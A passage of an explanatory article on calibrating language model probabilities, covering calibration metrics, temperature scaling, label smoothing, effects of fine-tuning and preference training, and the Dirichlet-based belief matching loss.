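# Belief matching and conformal prediction for calibrating language model probabilities

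## What it means for a language model's probability to be calibrated

A language model is a neural network that takes in some text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude generate all their text this way. A model is calibrated if its probabilities can be read as confidence, so that answers it gives a probability of 90% are right about nine times in ten. Language models are often not calibrated. Belief matching and conformal prediction both start from the network's ordinary probabilities, but they respond to this problem in quite different ways.

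### From tokens to text

Language models work on tokens, which are the entries of a fixed vocabulary. Common words have their own token, while rare words are split into several. In an example from the lecture notes for *COMS 4705*, a natural language processing course at Columbia University, "undoubtedly" stays whole and "beeaaaach" is split. Vocabularies are large, with 128,256 tokens in Meta's Llama 3.1, according to *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025).

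For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

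To generate text, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. In the textbook's example, "the" has a probability of 0.77 once "all" has been added. The program usually draws each token at random in proportion to the probabilities, because always picking the most probable token (greedy decoding) produces generic and often repetitive text. It may first divide all the logits by a number called the sampling temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and makes unlikely tokens even less likely.

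A language model learns its probabilities by training on a very large body of text. At each position, the training loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This pushes a token's probability towards how often that token comes next in such text. The loss does not measure whether the sentence is true. Later training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, shifts the probabilities again.

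### Calibrated about what?

The usual definition comes from work on classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $\hat{P}$ for the confidence attached to it and $Y$ for the true class. Perfect calibration then means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

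If a model is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes at 0.8 are right. Calibration describes a whole collection of predictions and doesn't identify which ones are wrong. It is also separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated model that reports 0.7 every time and is right 70% of the time.

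The correct label for a photograph of a cat is clear, but a probability assigned to generated text can refer to at least five different events. A model may be calibrated for one of these events and badly miscalibrated for another.

The narrowest event is that a particular token comes next. Its probability can be enough for a multiple-choice question, where the next token (A, B, C or D) is the entire answer. It is less informative in running text. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's" as the first token of a reply, yet put all of it on replies that name Paris as the capital of France.

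One can also ask for the probability of an exact string. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ it is the product of the token probabilities, each taken given everything before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

In the textbook example, "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The product shrinks as the text gets longer, so even a sound sentence of twenty tokens at 0.95 each has a probability of about 0.36. Researchers often take the $T$-th root to make strings of different lengths comparable. This gives 0.95 for the twenty-token sentence, but the result is an average per token, not the probability of any event.

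What a reader usually cares about is a meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three strings and one answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, handle this with a function $B$ that maps every string $z$ to a class of strings with the same meaning. The probability of class $k$ is the sum over its wordings:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z \,:\, B_x(z) = k} p(z \mid x)$$

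If the three wordings had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, no single string would get more than 0.5, but the semantic confidence in Paris would be 0.9. Nobody can add up all possible wordings, so Nakkiran and colleagues sample several answers from the model, use a second language model to reduce each to a short standard form, and take the share of the most common form as the confidence. This share measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, and only testing can show whether it matches the rate of correct answers.

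A long answer may be neither right nor wrong as a whole, as when a biography contains nine true statements and one false one. The natural event to assign a probability to is then that a single claim is true. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) recommends factual claims or similar units as the target for longer responses, but warns that grouping texts by meaning and judging claims can both introduce errors.

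Finally, calibration can refer to the correctness of a whole answer, if the task allows answers to be judged right or wrong, as mathematics does. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), an output consists of several reasoning steps followed by a final answer. A correctness function compares only the tokens of the final answer with the known solution and returns 1 or 0. Confidence is harder to define, because one could use the probabilities of the answer tokens alone or include those of the reasoning, and combine them in various ways.

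One can also ignore the token probabilities and ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or show it a proposed answer and ask how likely it is to be true. Studies disagree about which of these signals is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the ranking can change with how the comparison is set up, even when the answers are the same. A calibration figure for a language model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which event it refers to and where the confidence came from.

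### Measuring it

Once those two choices are made, every standard measure of calibration uses just two numbers per answer: a confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

The most widely reported is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and in each bin $B_m$ compares the average confidence with the fraction that were right:

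$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 26 are right. Accuracy is 0.80 in the first group and 0.65 in the second, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, and a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the first group's point is below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and the second group's is slightly above it.

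ECE has two weaknesses, both visible in this example. First, it depends on the bins. If all 100 answers go in one bin, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE drops to 0.04 although the model has not changed. This happens because overconfidence in one group now partly cancels underconfidence in the other. Second, ECE can be zero even when the model's confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model had reported 0.74 for every answer, its ECE would be exactly 0, because it got 74 of the 100 answers right.

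This is why careful studies report other measures next to it. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Log loss, also known as negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, punishes confident mistakes much harder, and without limit as the confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1:

$$\text{LL} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[\, y_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - \hat{p}_i) \,\bigr]$$

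With more than two classes, each term is minus the log of the probability given to the true class, which is the loss used to train language models. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest average score by reporting the true probability.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is different from calibration. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

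The table compares the example model with the constant model and with a corrected version of the example model, which outputs 0.80 instead of 0.9 and 0.65 instead of 0.6.

| | Original (0.9 / 0.6) | Constant (0.74) | Corrected (0.80 / 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.194 | 0.192 | 0.187 |
| Log loss | 0.588 | 0.573 | 0.559 |
| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The constant model narrowly beats the original even on the Brier score and log loss. Both scores reflect calibration and the ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and the original's overconfidence hurts its scores slightly more than this ability helps them. The corrected model is best or tied for best on every metric. The correction leaves AUROC unchanged, as does any change to the probabilities that preserves their order.

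This takes little extra work, since most benchmarks already record which answers were right. Yet Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

Guo and colleagues propose that classifiers become overconfident because of how they are trained. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its log loss by raising its confidence in them, and a large network has the capacity to do so. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting to the log loss, so its probabilities got worse even as its classifications improved.

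Their remedy, temperature scaling, leaves the trained network as it is and divides its logits by a single number $T > 0$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j / T}}$$

One chooses the $T$ with the lowest log loss on held-out examples. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, and as $T$ grows the probability of every class approaches $1/K$. With $T = 2$ the four words of the textbook example would have probabilities of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The order of the classes never changes, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. For one deep image classifier on CIFAR-100, tuning this one parameter cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible variant with a full matrix of parameters overfitted the held-out set and raised the ECE to 25.5%. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes temperature scaling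 as arguably the most common calibration method.

Temperature scaling uses the same formula as sampling temperature, but the calibration temperature is fitted to data, whereas a user sets the sampling temperature to make text more varied or more predictable. Calibrating a language model by rescaling the logits it samples from also changes what it writes. Abbasli and colleagues distinguish two ways of applying the method to language models: rescaling the logits over the whole vocabulary at each step, which can take a lot of memory, or rescaling only the final confidence of each candidate answer. For closed models such as GPT-4o, outsiders can get log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so they cannot rescale the full logits. A temperature fitted on tokens does not necessarily calibrate confidence in meanings, a problem that *Improving Semantic Uncertainty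 Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) addresses.

Label smoothing acts earlier, during training. The ordinary target gives the correct class a 1 and every other class a 0, and a softmax can reach that only if the gap between the logits grows without end. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, state the softened target as

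$$y_k^{\text{LS}} = y_k (1 - \alpha) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number such as 0.1. With four classes the correct one now has a target of 0.925 and the others 0.025 each, and a logit gap of about 3.6 meets it exactly, so training has no reason to push further. In an English-to-German translation model, smoothing reduced the ECE of next-token predictions from 0.056 to 0.019, almost the same as temperature scaling at 0.018. There was a price. The log loss got worse, and the logits lost information about which wrong classes resemble the right one.

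Whether temperature scaling or label smoothing works better depends on how far the test questions differ from the training data. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence. On questions like those in the training data, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 2.5% to 0.9%, while label smoothing raised it to 10%. On a deliberately harder set, temperature scaling barely changed the ECE, from 12.6% to 12.8%, while label smoothing reduced it to 5.7%. How well a correction learned on held-out data works depends on how closely those data resemble the later questions, and this is also true of conformal prediction.

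### A better number or a guaranteed rate

Belief matching aims to improve a model's probabilities, while conformal prediction takes the model's scores as they are and limits how often the result is wrong. *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability* (Joo, Chung and Seo, 2020) proposed belief matching for classifiers. It argues that label smoothing is flawed because it softens every target by the same amount, regardless of how many observations support it, and uses Bayes' rule to set the amount instead. The network then outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities, and its mean serves as the confidence. Conformal prediction works with good or bad scores, using held-out examples to build a set of answers, or to cut down a text, so that the result is wrong no more often than a rate chosen in advance. Asked for the capital of Australia,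 a model trained by belief matching might return "Canberra, 0.8". A conformal procedure might return "Canberra or Sydney", with a guarantee that sets built this way contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The 90% describes the procedure over many questions, not the probability that this particular set contains the capital of Australia.

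## How well ordinary token probabilities are calibrated

How much belief matching and conformal prediction can add depends on how well calibrated a model's ordinary token probabilities already are. A base model has only gone through pretraining, the initial training to predict the next token. Most of the evidence suggests that the further training used to turn a base model into a chat model makes its probabilities less reliable.

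### Adding up the wordings

A model asked for the capital of France may split its probability among several replies that name Paris. It can give the one-word reply "Paris" a probability of 0.5 even when its semantic confidence, the total probability of all replies that name Paris, is 0.95. The 0.5 may be quite accurate as a forecast of wording, since perhaps half of all people would reply with just that word. The gap widens when there are more ways to say the same thing, so the string probability of a one-word answer is not comparable with that of a full sentence.

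Recalibrating the string probabilities would not solve this. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task-Aware Calibration* that there are too many possible strings for this to be practical, and that many of them mean the same thing. They instead map each output to one of a short list of outcomes that matter for the task, such as mapping "Very harmful, so five" to a rating of 5. They then calibrate the probabilities of those outcomes on held-out data.

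### Semantic calibration in base models

Nakkiran and colleagues also group outputs by meaning, but they ask whether the resulting probabilities are calibrated without correction. They draw 50 samples per question and measure semantic confidence, the share of samples that give the most common answer. In a semantically calibrated model, the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions on which its share is 70%. The prompt contains five example questions with answers, and the sampling temperature is 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For trivia, a second language model also judges which shortened answers agree, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" count as the same answer.

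They ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school maths), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, whose factual questions were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths, with a chain of thought, writing out their reasoning before the answer.

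Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference, as even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Earlier studies had found that larger base models are better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the probability being assessed is that of a single next token. A weak model can be calibrated in this sense if its answers vary more on the questions it tends to get wrong.

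The result covers only the probability of the most common answer. Calibration of the entire list of answer probabilities is a much stronger property, and measuring it would be computationally infeasible when there are many possible answers.

### Why next-token training can produce it

Nothing in pretraining explicitly rewards calibration over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by noting that a miscalibrated model would be missing an easy way to lower its training loss. Take a group of questions on which a model's semantic confidence is $c$ and its most common answer is right at a rate $a$. One could multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by the same factor $e^{\tau}$ and rescale so that all probabilities again sum to one. The average log loss on the correct answers then changes by

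$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\tau$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this function is $c - a$, so a small step in the right direction lowers the loss whenever confidence and accuracy differ. If they are equal, no value of $\tau$ lowers it, because the function is convex. With a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.6, the best $\tau$ is about −0.44, which lowers the confidence to 0.6 and the log loss by 0.023 per answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result that, for any way of grouping strings, a model is perfectly calibrated over the groups exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its log loss. They call a model that cannot be improved by such an adjustment locally loss optimal.

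The rest of the argument is less secure because it assumes that pretraining finds all the easy improvements of this kind, which has only partial theoretical support. Another complication is that a language model writes one token at a time. To shift probability away from answers that name Paris, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token. The network must therefore be able to estimate from the question alone how likely it is to end up naming Paris, though not whether Paris is correct. If this account is right, a base model should be calibrated whenever it can predict its own answer before it starts writing.

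To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to immediately output the distribution of each model's eventual answers to GSM8K questions. Where the add-on learned this well, the underlying model was well calibrated. Calibration error was large only when the models used chain of thought and when the smallest model answered in sentences. These results are consistent with the theory, though they include only 15 data points from one dataset.

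The theory also explains why language models differ from the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. Developers of language models watch the log loss on held-out data and stop training before it rises, whereas people who train classifiers often keep training after it does.

### Where semantic calibration breaks down

Chain-of-thought reasoning makes base models underconfident on maths problems. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it. If 30 of 50 chains reach the correct number and the other 20 give various other answers, the semantic confidence is 0.6 even though the majority answer is nearly certain to be right. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning lets a model reach answers it could not have predicted from the question,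 so the argument from training loss no longer applies.

Models with further training were often miscalibrated in all three styles, and usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and that fine-tuned version further trained on human or AI preferences between pairs of answers. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because pretraining and fine-tuning on examples both use log loss, a proper scoring rule, and preference training does not.

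Even for base models, the theory only covers questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that reproduces what people write could give the same popular but false answer 50 times out of 50.

### Instruction tuning and label smoothing

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains a model further with log loss on instructions paired with good responses. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that this made open models visibly overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The argument from training loss does not explain why instruction tuning would harm calibration.

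The two findings are compatible. Instruction data differ considerably from exam questions, and low log loss on one kind of text does not guarantee calibration on another. Huang and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Fine-tuning tends to make the features a network computes from its input less varied, and a bound from earlier work links this to worse calibration on unfamiliar data. The bound relies on strong assumptions about the input distribution, so it makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it for language models.

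They address this with label smoothing during instruction tuning, spreading a tenth of each training target evenly over the vocabulary. The table gives the ECE on MMLU without and with smoothing, for three models and three sets of instruction data.

| Instruction data | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.4% → 9.4% | 11.3% → 7.3% | 34.3% → 12.5% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 9.6% → 2.8% | 5.0% → 1.2% | 34.1% → 2.0% |
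| OpenHermes | 7.1% → 1.4% | 3.8% → 1.6% | 35.3% → 1.6% |

Smoothing reduced the error in all nine cases and never changed accuracy by more than 1.1 percentage points. Without smoothing, Llama 3 8B had three times as much error after training on Alpaca as after training on OpenHermes. Huang and colleagues also show that smoothing amounts to a Bayesian estimate that uses the same prior for every input, a restriction that belief matching tries to remove.

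Smoothing helped much less in the smaller Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues trace this to the last layer of the network, which turns a list of $D$ internal numbers into one logit per token. If those numbers and the layer's weights are bounded, the logits can only lie so far apart, and the limit grows with $\sqrt{D}$. The softmax then has a ceiling. If no logit can exceed another by more than $g$, the top token in a vocabulary of size $|V|$ has a probability of at most

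$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + (|V| - 1)\,e^{-g}}$$

With $g = 12$, the ceiling on confidence is 0.84 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 0.56 for Llama 3's 128,256 and 0.39 for 256,000. It is therefore harder for a small model with a large vocabulary to become overconfident. Label smoothing can only lower confidence, so it has little to correct in such a model.

Gemma 2 2B does not fit this account easily. It has a small hidden layer and the largest vocabulary of the three models in the table, but it was by far the most overconfident and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma 2's cap on its logits. That explanation is puzzling, because a cap limits how far apart the logits can be, which should by itself reduce confidence.

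Smoothing can also take a lot of memory, because the smoothed loss involves the logit of every token in the vocabulary. A standard implementation needed 28 gigabytes for the loss and gradients on 8,192 tokens of text with Gemma 2's vocabulary. Huang and colleagues wrote a version that needs 1.2 gigabytes.

### Preference training

After instruction tuning, developers usually train a model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second network learns to score answers the way they do, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second network. It takes a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same prompt $x$ and minimizes

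$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the rejected one's, so it does not train either probability to match how often an answer is correct.

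OpenAI reported in 2023 that RLHF had worsened GPT-4's calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute this kind of effect to preference collapse, a known side effect of preference training. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that reflected their views would split its probability 70 to 30, but preference training tends to push the split much further towards the favoured answer. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same thing happens on multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

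One study took four open models that had undergone preference training and tested them on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Confidence was the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of A, B, C and D. The study then compared three corrections: temperature scaling, label smoothing and further fine-tuning on the correct answers to 3,000 similar questions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

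| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Fine-tuning on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 19.0% | 2.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 18.7% | 6.5% |

Fine-tuning on questions gave the best calibration for every model and slightly improved accuracy. The quality of the models' ordinary answers, as judged by GPT-4, stayed about the same. On a different exam, ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning beat temperature scaling by a wider margin for Olmo 2 and Mistral, but the two methods were level for Llama, and temperature scaling did better for Vicuna. Label smoothing, which was very effective during instruction tuning, did little for most models at this late stage.

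When Xiao and colleagues trained the models harder, on the text of the questions as well as the answers, accuracy rose from 43–63% to 60–85%. Calibration got worse, but an extra penalty on calibration error kept the ECE between 4.7% and 9.9%. They conclude that a model can't be perfectly calibrated above a certain accuracy threshold. Where that threshold lies for a given network is an open problem. It can only limit what the network learns by itself, because reporting the model's overall accuracy as its confidence on every question would still give an ECE of zero.

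Most of a model's calibration error can arise before preference training. In *CATTO*, Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B to reason and then choose a label or an option on five datasets. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the ECE was between 22% and 28%. DPO raised it by at most 1.6 points on four datasets and lowered it by 2.3 points on the fifth. The reasoning may have contributed to the high initial error, since chains of thought also worsened the calibration of base models. Label smoothing reduced the error on four datasets, but on CommonsenseQA it raised the ECE from 26% to 42%.

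CATTO adds a term to the DPO loss that penalizes the absolute gap between a token's confidence and an estimate of whether the token is correct. This lowered ECE by 2 to 8 points compared with DPO, but ECE was still 15% to 26%. The remaining error may be partly due to the absolute gap not being a proper scoring rule. For a token that is right 70% of the time, the expected gap is smallest at a confidence of 1, not 0.7.

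Estimates of how much alignment tuning harms calibration also depend on how a study measures confidence and calibration. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, tested open models on five multiple-choice benchmarks before and after alignment tuning. In some cases the ECE fell after tuning, for example with Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU. But calibration got worse for every model on every task when they used a measure that checks the probabilities of all the options, not just the chosen one, and took confidence from the option's letter instead of its full text.

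A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities suit a particular purpose. Tomov and colleagues used a model's probabilities to pick the output with the lowest expected loss, such as the rating with the smallest expected error. Recalibration improved the choices, but the size of the improvement was mostly uncorrelated with the ECE before recalibration. ECE is calculated from whether the top answer is right, not how wrong it is, which matters for a rating.

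### Errors in long texts

The tests above concern questions with short final answers. For long passages there is often no single right answer to compare with, so Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, use a different standard. They compare the model's log loss on text it writes itself, which is its entropy, with its log loss on text written by people:

$$H(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \hat p}\left[-\log \hat p(Y)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}(p^* \,\|\, \hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\left[-\log \hat p(Y)\right]$$

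A model $\hat p$ is entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text, which is drawn from $p^*$. If its entropy is too high, its text tends to become incoherent, and if it is too low, the text becomes repetitive. Entropy calibration describes a model's average uncertainty and does not measure whether any particular statement is true.

Cao and colleagues tested four families of base models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a solution to a coding problem, and generated up to 1,024 more. On human text, the log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly as the passage went on. In the models' own text, entropy per token started close to that level and then kept rising. In training, a model predicts each token from human text, but when it generates, its input also includes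 its own earlier tokens, including any slightly odd ones. In theory, a model whose total divergence from human text is $\varepsilon$ can be off by as much as $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$ at token $t$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.11 at the first token and about 3.2 at the thousandth.

Larger models are barely better calibrated on prose. Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model whose output deteriorates whenever it writes a token it saw only once in training. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of writing such a token falls with the amount of training data $m$ as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. In the stories and Wikipedia passages, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is almost zero, because more data keep bringing in new rare tokens. In code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33. The measured exponents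 were similar to these predictions. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, doubling the size of a model reduced the error by only about 9% on prose and 22% on code. The link between $\alpha$ and the rate of improvement is still tentative because it rests on just three datasets.

Chatbots still write long, coherent answers. Cao and colleagues found that a sampling temperature below 1 and instruction tuning both lower entropy but raise the log loss on human text, so the model covers less of what people might write. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy was too low. Cao and colleagues also prove that a procedure could in principle fix the entropy without raising the log loss, by adjusting each token according to how uncertain the text after it would be. The procedure is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

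*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an agent takes many steps to complete a task, calibrated confidence in each step does not give calibrated confidence in the whole task, because errors at different steps are correlated. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, all ten succeed about 35% of the time if the steps are independent, but 90% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the confidence that agents stated in words did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the tasks.

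### Who can see the probabilities

The evidence on pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training comes mainly from models with public weights, none of them larger than 72 billion parameters. Anyone who runs such a model can read every logit, apply temperature scaling or fine-tune it. Users of a closed model see only what the company shows. GPT-4o's users can see the probabilities of 20 tokens per position, which is often enough to score a multiple-choice letter but doesn't let them apply label smoothing or change the training in any other way.

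Semantic confidence depends only on how often sampled answers agree, so it can be computed without token probabilities. Some conformal methods build their scores from such counts. Fifty samples cost about fifty times as much as one answer, and they reflect the model's own distribution only if the provider allows sampling at a temperature of 1.

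## Belief matching as a training loss

Belief matching replaces the log loss with a loss derived from Bayes' rule, without changing the network's architecture. The loss is applied during training, so only people who can train or fine-tune a model can use it. Joo and colleagues designed the method for classifiers with a fixed list of $K$ classes. A language model predicting its next token is such a classifier, with one class for each token in the vocabulary.

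### The Dirichlet distribution

An ordinary classifier outputs one list of class probabilities, such as 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for the options A to D of an exam question. A Dirichlet distribution expresses uncertainty about the list itself. It assigns a density to every list $z = (z_1, \dots, z_K)$ of probabilities that sum to one:

$$\text{Dir}(z; \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_{k} \Gamma(\alpha_k)} \prod_{k=1}^{K} z_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

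The parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ can be any positive numbers. The gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends the factorial to non-integers, only makes the total probability equal one. The average probability of class $k$ is $m_k = \alpha_k / \alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters. This sum is called the concentration, and it determines how much $z_k$ varies around its average $m_k$. The standard deviation of $z_k$ is $\sqrt{m_k (1 - m_k)/(\alpha_0 + 1)}$.

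The parameters (2.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and (70, 10, 10, 10) both give A an average probability of 0.7. The first set has a concentration of 4, and the standard deviation of A's probability is 0.20, so lists that give A a probability of 0.5 or 0.9 are quite plausible. The second set has a concentration of 100, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.05. If all the parameters are 1, the distribution is flat and every list is equally likely.

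The concentration does not affect the forecast of a single answer. Drawing a list at random and then an answer from that list gives A 70% of the time in both cases. The mean is therefore the confidence that a calibration test would check.

### A label as one observation

Joo and colleagues assume that each input $x$ has its own unknown list $z$ of class probabilities, and that a label is one random draw from it. Before seeing any label, they describe $z$ by a prior distribution, $\text{Dir}(\beta)$. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior density by the probability of the observed label $y$, which is $z_y$. In the Dirichlet formula this just raises one exponent by 1. If the labels for an input contain class $k$ a total of $c_k$ times, the posterior distribution is

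$$p(z \mid x, \text{labels}) = \text{Dir}(\beta + c)$$

Suppose ten people label a blurry photograph, and seven choose A, two B, one C and none D. With a flat prior, the posterior is Dir(8, 3, 2, 1), and the mean probability of A is 8/14, or 0.57. If a hundred people label it in the same proportions, the posterior is Dir(71, 21, 11, 1), and the mean is 0.68. The flat prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary label for each of the four classes, so it matters less as the number of real labels grows.

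Ordinary training has no such prior. Most inputs have only one label, and for these the log loss keeps pushing the probability of the labelled class towards 1, which Guo and colleagues see as the source of overconfidence. The Bayesian target for such an input is Dir(2, 1, 1, 1), which gives the labelled class a mean probability of 0.4. A network can reach this target exactly.

### Fitting the network to the posterior

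Counting labels gives no posterior for inputs outside the training set, so a network has to predict one from the input. Joo and colleagues take the network's logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ and use their exponentials as Dirichlet parameters:

$$\alpha_k(x) = e^{f_k(x)}$$

The mean of this distribution is the softmax, $e^{f_k} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$, so a network trained by belief matching computes its class probabilities by the usual formula. The concentration is the sum $\sum_j e^{f_j}$, which the softmax divides out. The four logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 from the textbook example give a concentration of 7.5. Adding 2 to each logit leaves the probabilities at 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 but raises the concentration to 55. Such a shift does not change the log loss, so training with the log loss does not control it.

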